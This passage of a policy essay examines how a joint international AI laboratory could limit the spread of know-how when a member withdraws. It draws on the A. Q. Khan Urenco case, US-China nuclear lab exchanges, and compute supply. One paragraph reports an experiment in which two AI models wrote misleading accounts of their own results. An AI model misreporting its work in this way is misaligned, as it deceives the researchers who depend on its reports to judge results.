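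A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. In October, agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

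Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software for running finished models. A government with a stolen copy of a model's weights would still need engineers who could write this software.

Researchers still make most of the decisions about what to work on. In OpenAI's September figures, high-level planning was a minimal share of agents' output. The British government's AI Security Institute *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) describes the same division of labour, but adds that AI systems also propose and test their own ideas in some projects. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They said people had come up with the ideas they examined behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key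 insights for that model's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could do without that human advantage. Two models each received 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way to improve an already trained model. Human researchers had recently published such a method, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models wrote misleading accounts of their results.

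The follow-up tests are more relevant to tacit knowledge. Newer models whose training data probably included the human researchers' paper still failed to match its results, and so did Fable 5 when given the text. Collins's laser builders also had trouble reproducing results from a written account. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. But the experiment covered only one method, and a model may fail because it is not yet capable enough, even if the paper contains everything a good researcher would need.

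The misleading write-ups suggest that a laboratory with thousands of AI-written results also needs experienced people who can spot a false result, as Zhou Guangzhao did.

Even with these weaknesses, AI seems to be speeding up research considerably. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the evaluators analysed the tests, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

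A researcher who leaves such a laboratory also loses access to its agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or more than $500,000 over 220 working days. The heaviest users' bills reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A researcher returning home could buy similar agents if the home government had the money and the companies agreed to sell, but would lose access to any model the laboratory had not yet released.

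Skill seems to be moving from people into models, starting with troubleshooting and the supervision of training runs. If this continues, visitors to a joint laboratory may learn less of that work by doing it, because agents will do it for them. In late 2026 visitors could still learn to choose problems and to tell a real result from a false one, which are also the easiest skills to use elsewhere.

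### Compute and fissile material

India's scientists could do little towards a bomb until they had a reactor to make plutonium. A researcher who returns from a joint AI laboratory to a country without chips would be in a similar position. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic would spend the three-year budget that Petropoulos and colleagues propose in less than a year.

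Like fissile material, advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers. Inspectors can count them, but it is harder to see what their owners use them for. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% the following week. OpenAI's researchers shifted about 85% of the freed capacity to other models. A government that accepted limits on one kind of AI research could redirect its chips just as quickly.

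Compute is also easier to get from abroad than plutonium, because a laboratory can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Chinese companies have rented American chips this way when they could not import them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

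The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Its researchers would keep their skills and could continue working, more slowly, with the chips they had. A bomb programme without enough fissile material cannot make a slower or smaller start in the same way. But Moonshot's estimate assumes that the company can keep up with rivals' methods with fewer chips to test them on.

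## Staff and exit rules for a joint AI laboratory

A country that left a joint AI laboratory would lose its share of the chips. The laboratory could also cut off its access to unreleased models and ask for documents back. But the country's researchers would go home with what they had learned, which no rule could take back.

Rules that members agree in advance can still affect how many people learn a skill, how much of the work each person sees, and how old their knowledge is when their government wants to use it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands wrote staff rules for a joint uranium enrichment project that began in 1970. A Pakistani metallurgist got round the rules within five years, largely because nobody applied them.

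### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuge

The British, Dutch and West German governments agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together, and in 1971 they founded a company, Urenco, to do it. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for bombs as well as for power stations, so a joint committee of the governments supervised the work. According to Hansard (1979), the record of debates in the British parliament, people from any other country could see confidential information only if the committee expressly agreed. The governments also shared minimum security standards, but each was responsible for applying them at home.

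In 1972 FDO, an Amsterdam subcontractor that worked on centrifuges, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist from Pakistan. He stayed for about three years and spent a short time as a translator at the Almelo plant. Nobody asked the joint committee to approve him. In 1975 he returned to Pakistan, where he became director of a secret project to build a similar plant, according to a document in the National Security Archive. The Dutch authorities did not tell the committee that he had left and reported the apparent breach only long afterwards.

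A secret Dutch inquiry concluded in 1979 that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch website on nuclear power. This probably included manufacturing methods for the 4-M, a newer design than the ones people thought he had taken. The version the government gave parliament did not mention the 4-M, and the full report came out only in 2005. A member country that has let secrets escape has good reason to keep quiet about it, so a joint laboratory would be unwise to rely on each country to check its own staff.

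Khan's case cannot show how much his skill alone was worth, because other things he brought may also have helped Pakistan. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel points out that the inquiry also recorded a serious suspicion that he had stolen blueprints. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who raised the affair in London, thought Khan's most important knowledge might be commercial, because he knew where to buy parts that Pakistan could not make. In a 1980 cable from the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*, American diplomats reported that a Dutch firm had supplied Pakistan with about 6,200 steel tubes for centrifuges in 1976. Khan also kept in touch with former colleagues, and his letters to them are among the released government papers in Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*.

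Pakistan therefore still needed foreign equipment after Khan went home, and other governments had a chance to withhold it. Dalyell argued that if the Dutch had told them about Khan, British officials would have understood sooner why Pakistan wanted inverters, which are electrical equipment used in centrifuge plants. Britain did not control exports of suitable inverters until November 1978, three years after Khan left the Netherlands.

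But a warning helps only if governments act on it. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, later said he had learned in 1975 that Khan was stealing secrets. According to Dawn, he claimed that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him. This is one politician's memory, but if he is right, the tubes left the country a year after he learned what Khan was doing.

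The courts were no more effective. Prosecutors did not issue an arrest warrant because they could not have Khan extradited, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality and nobody tried him again, according to the Dutch party SP's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016). A confidentiality agreement would be just as hard to enforce against an AI researcher whose own government wanted the information.

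### Plants that their operators cannot look into

In 1979 the joint committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle but that the members needed to apply them better. It arranged for regular reports from the security authorities of all three countries. Later the governments went much further. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe how Urenco moved its know-how into a separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company, which it shares equally with a French firm. That company designs and makes the centrifuges that Urenco operates, and in principle Urenco's operators have no access to the technology inside them.

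A plant in New Mexico began operating on these terms in 2010, under a treaty the United States signed with the three governments in 1992. The American hosts get enriched uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge. The exceptions are safety regulators and the people who assemble the machines, who receive limited secret information under formal agreements about how to handle it.

If the partnership broke down, the United States would have a working plant on its soil but few people who knew how to build another from the same design. A joint AI laboratory could similarly let members use finished models over the internet without giving them the weights. Members would have to trust a system they could not examine, so they would probably demand exceptions for their own safety testers, as the American regulators did.

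This arrangement is much less useful for research, because the people who design the next centrifuge have to know how it works. The governments could reduce the number of people with that knowledge because running a plant takes different skills from designing one. A laboratory that exists to develop new models would have far more staff who need to see how the models work.

### When American and Chinese weapons scientists met

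The argument for admitting a rival's scientists draws on the contacts between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories from the late 1970s. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) is an insider's history by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997.

In January 1979 Harold Agnew, who then ran Los Alamos, told a Chinese physicist over dinner in Washington that he was interested in defence science. He did not know that the physicist was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experiments for China's first bomb. A few years later Agnew walked through the tunnels at China's nuclear test site and took home rock samples. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what American visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese explosions more precisely.

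From 1984, American laboratories taught the Chinese to measure and keep track of their nuclear material, so that they would notice if any went missing. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had completed long visits, and Hecker credits them with laying the foundation of their country's system. This skill protects everyone, because stolen plutonium could be used anywhere.

The exchange between the weapons laboratories ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and that this had probably saved it time, but thought Chinese designers had more likely used the secrets to guide their own work than to copy an American warhead. The panel thought the laboratory contacts might be valuable for safety and recommended assessing them separately. Hecker writes that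 nobody has proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos.

When the two sides tried to resume the exchange after 2003, a Chinese general wanted the Americans to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Americans would agree only to "legal". Meanwhile, China's weapons scientists kept working with Russia's, as they had since the early 1990s. The United States therefore lost much of its insight into the Chinese programme, but the break did not isolate China.

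Hecker promoted the exchange and has an interest in defending it, but his account also contains the best argument against it. He thinks China was less interested in "what" the Americans knew than in "how" they did research, because a good way of working stays useful after specific information has gone out of date. Scientists who returned from the United States brought more careful experimental habits and insisted on checking computer programs against experiments. China's weapons academy later opened its own graduate school, partly to pass on tacit knowledge now that it no longer tested weapons. If Hecker is right, rivals could learn how to run a good laboratory from a joint one even if it kept every document secret.

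### Which safety skills can rivals share?

When Agnew visited the test site, his hosts asked for help with permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, since the United States also had an interest in preventing an unauthorised Chinese launch.

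The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that such help depends partly on how complicated the technology is. A government can share the idea of a simple safety device by describing it in general terms. A complicated system also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pass on by working together for a long time, and they may reveal weapon secrets while doing so. Governments are therefore more likely to share complicated safety technology if their scientists already know and trust one another, which is an argument for building those contacts before they are needed.

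Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI than in a lock. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both safer and more useful. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon involve information that governments keep secret for good reason. The paper describes shared protocols and methods for verifying agreements as more suitable for rivals. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious, suggesting that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and stick to subjects such as reporting incidents.

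RAND's advice would best protect capabilities but lose most of the tacit safety skill Ding has in mind. The Chinese specialists who came to Los Alamos learned to account for plutonium partly by spending time there, and a form for reporting lost plutonium would not have taught them the same skill.

### Admission and membership tiers

Nobody has run a joint AI laboratory of this kind, so we infer the likely effects of its staff rules from the nuclear cases.

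The Dutch would have caught Khan if they had applied Urenco's rule on outsiders to a subcontractor. An AI laboratory would also depend on contractors, such as companies that run data centres or hire experts to write training data. A single office could vet all their staff as well as the laboratory's own. This would slow hiring and exclude some good people because of their nationality.

Vetting people on arrival also misses those whose aims change later. Dalyell believed that Khan came to Europe as a genuine student, and that somebody persuaded him to collect secrets only in the mid-1970s. Checking people again when they move to more sensitive work would probably catch more of these cases than a stricter check on arrival, though it would make colleagues feel less trusted.

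Membership tiers limit what people from each country may work on. Petropoulos and colleagues would use them to admit more countries later. A country in an outer tier might use finished models and join safety research without seeing how the laboratory trains its models. Its staff therefore could not take the training methods home, but they might still learn a great deal about how the laboratory works.

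An outer tier also has to offer something its members want. The American government restricted the exchange with China to subjects such as securing nuclear material. Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on that. Most of the others would have preferred to collaborate on basic science, and the Americans lost touch with many of the weapons designers they had met. If a joint AI laboratory gives a country only dull work, that country may send few of its best researchers, or spend its money on a rival laboratory instead.

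### Length of stay and mixed teams

In 1981 a Chinese vice-premier asked Louis Rosen, who ran a large accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up with Western science. Rosen advised him to send hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year, to immerse them in the work. A laboratory that wanted its visitors to learn less could therefore limit their stays to a few months. They might then see only part of one large training run and few of the ways a run can fail.

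This protection would seriously hamper the laboratory's work, because it would lose people just as they became useful and its permanent staff would always be teaching newcomers. Short visits don't stop ideas from spreading either, as P. K. Iyengar's tour of Dubna showed. Long stays can also make people less likely to take their knowledge home, because someone who has spent three years in a foreign city may have a partner and children there and may not go back.

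Dividing the work by task keeps each person from learning the whole process, as the British found with plutonium after their exclusion in 1946. But this protection fails if a country places someone at every stage, as Argonne encouraged its students' governments to do. The laboratory would therefore have to limit how many stages each country covers, as well as what each person sees. Dividing the work also makes researchers worse at finding faults that begin in stages they don't know.

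The laboratory also has to decide whether to mix nationalities within teams. A national team can leave together and continue its work at home, with the habits and trust it has already built. If Collins is right that some skill belongs to a community, forty people from forty mixed teams would take home less than a single team of forty. Their departure would also do less harm to the laboratory, because each team would lose only one member. The disadvantage of mixed teams is that every visitor learns from the best people of every other country.

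### Publication

If the laboratory published everything, a departing member would know little that others did not, apart from what its researchers had learned by practice. But countries and companies outside the laboratory would get the same methods without contributing anything. The laboratory could instead publish its safety work at once and hold back its training methods for six months or a year. Because AI know-how goes out of date quickly, the delay would remove much of the methods' value to outsiders.

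Secrecy also hurts researchers' careers, which could make a country's withdrawal more dangerous. Unlike the well-known Yugoslav scientists who found jobs abroad, AI researchers who have spent three years on secret projects have little to show a foreign employer, so they may depend more on their own government when it calls them home. A laboratory could reduce this problem by giving everyone some work they could publish.

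### Rules for leaving

The founding treaty could require a country to give six months' notice before it left. During that time its researchers would lose access to the newest work and move to older or published projects, so their most specific knowledge would be at least six months old when they went home. The notice period would not work if the government told its researchers to leave at once. The other members could keep the country's deposit as a penalty, but a government that badly wanted the knowledge would probably accept the loss.

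The laboratory should also collect documents and close computer accounts. This takes little effort and is worth doing, even though people can write down a good deal from memory.

A stronger measure would be to offer each researcher a job and a residence permit that did not depend on their country's membership. Many might accept, since the foreign researchers GAO interviewed in American laboratories typically planned to stay. The offer would not have kept Zhou Guangzhao, who volunteered to go home from Dubna. Researchers whose governments might punish their families for staying would face a painful choice. Countries that feared losing their best people would also have a reason not to send them.

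Members could agree from the start that some contact on safety, such as reports of serious incidents, would continue after a member withdraws. The argument over two words in a letter to a Chinese general shows how hard it can be to negotiate such contact after a quarrel.

### An invented member that sends 40 researchers

Suppose a country sends 40 researchers to the laboratory for three years. Ten prepare training data, ten supervise training runs, ten test models for dangerous abilities, and ten write the software that runs finished models. A new government then withdraws and calls them all home on the same day. The example is invented, and the effects of the rules are guesses.

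| After withdrawal the country | What would have changed this | Cost of that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 40 people with good judgement about experiments | A right to stay; if ten had accepted, 30 would have returned | Governments might send weaker candidates |
| Keeps people who know every stage of the work | A limit of two stages for each country | The country could help with only half the work |
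| Keeps groups that are used to working together | Mixed teams | Each visitor would have learned from more of the other members' experts |
| Keeps knowledge of the latest methods | Six months' notice, spent on older projects | 20 person-years away from the newest work |
| Keeps skill in testing models for danger | Nothing should; the others benefit too | Some of these tests involve secret information |
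| Lacks the model weights | Giving every member a copy | No member could ever take the copies back |
| Lacks the laboratory's AI agents | A licence to go on using them | The others would be helping a possible rival |
| Lacks the laboratory's chips | Building a data centre in that country | The government could seize it |

The 40 researchers have 120 person-years of experience. If each had stayed for only one year, with 13 or 14 there at a time, the total would have been 40 person-years. But 26 would have gone home before the withdrawal, some of them two years earlier. Their knowledge of particular methods would have been older, but they would have had time to teach other people, and no exit rule could have affected them.

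With all 40 at home, the country could start a laboratory quite quickly if it could buy or rent enough chips. It would have to train its models from scratch or start from an open-weight one. Its researchers would know which experiments were worth trying and which had already failed. They would probably make faster progress than an equally large group that had never worked at the joint laboratory, but it is hard to say how much faster.

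Where the laboratory puts its data centres might matter more than any of the staff rules. Members that pay for chips will want some of them on their own soil, for the jobs and the prestige. If the laboratory agreed, the new government would have trained people and a place for them to work from the first day, as India did with its Canadian reactor. Keeping all the chips in one or two countries would prevent this, but the other members would then depend on their hosts, and might reasonably ask what would happen to them if a host left.
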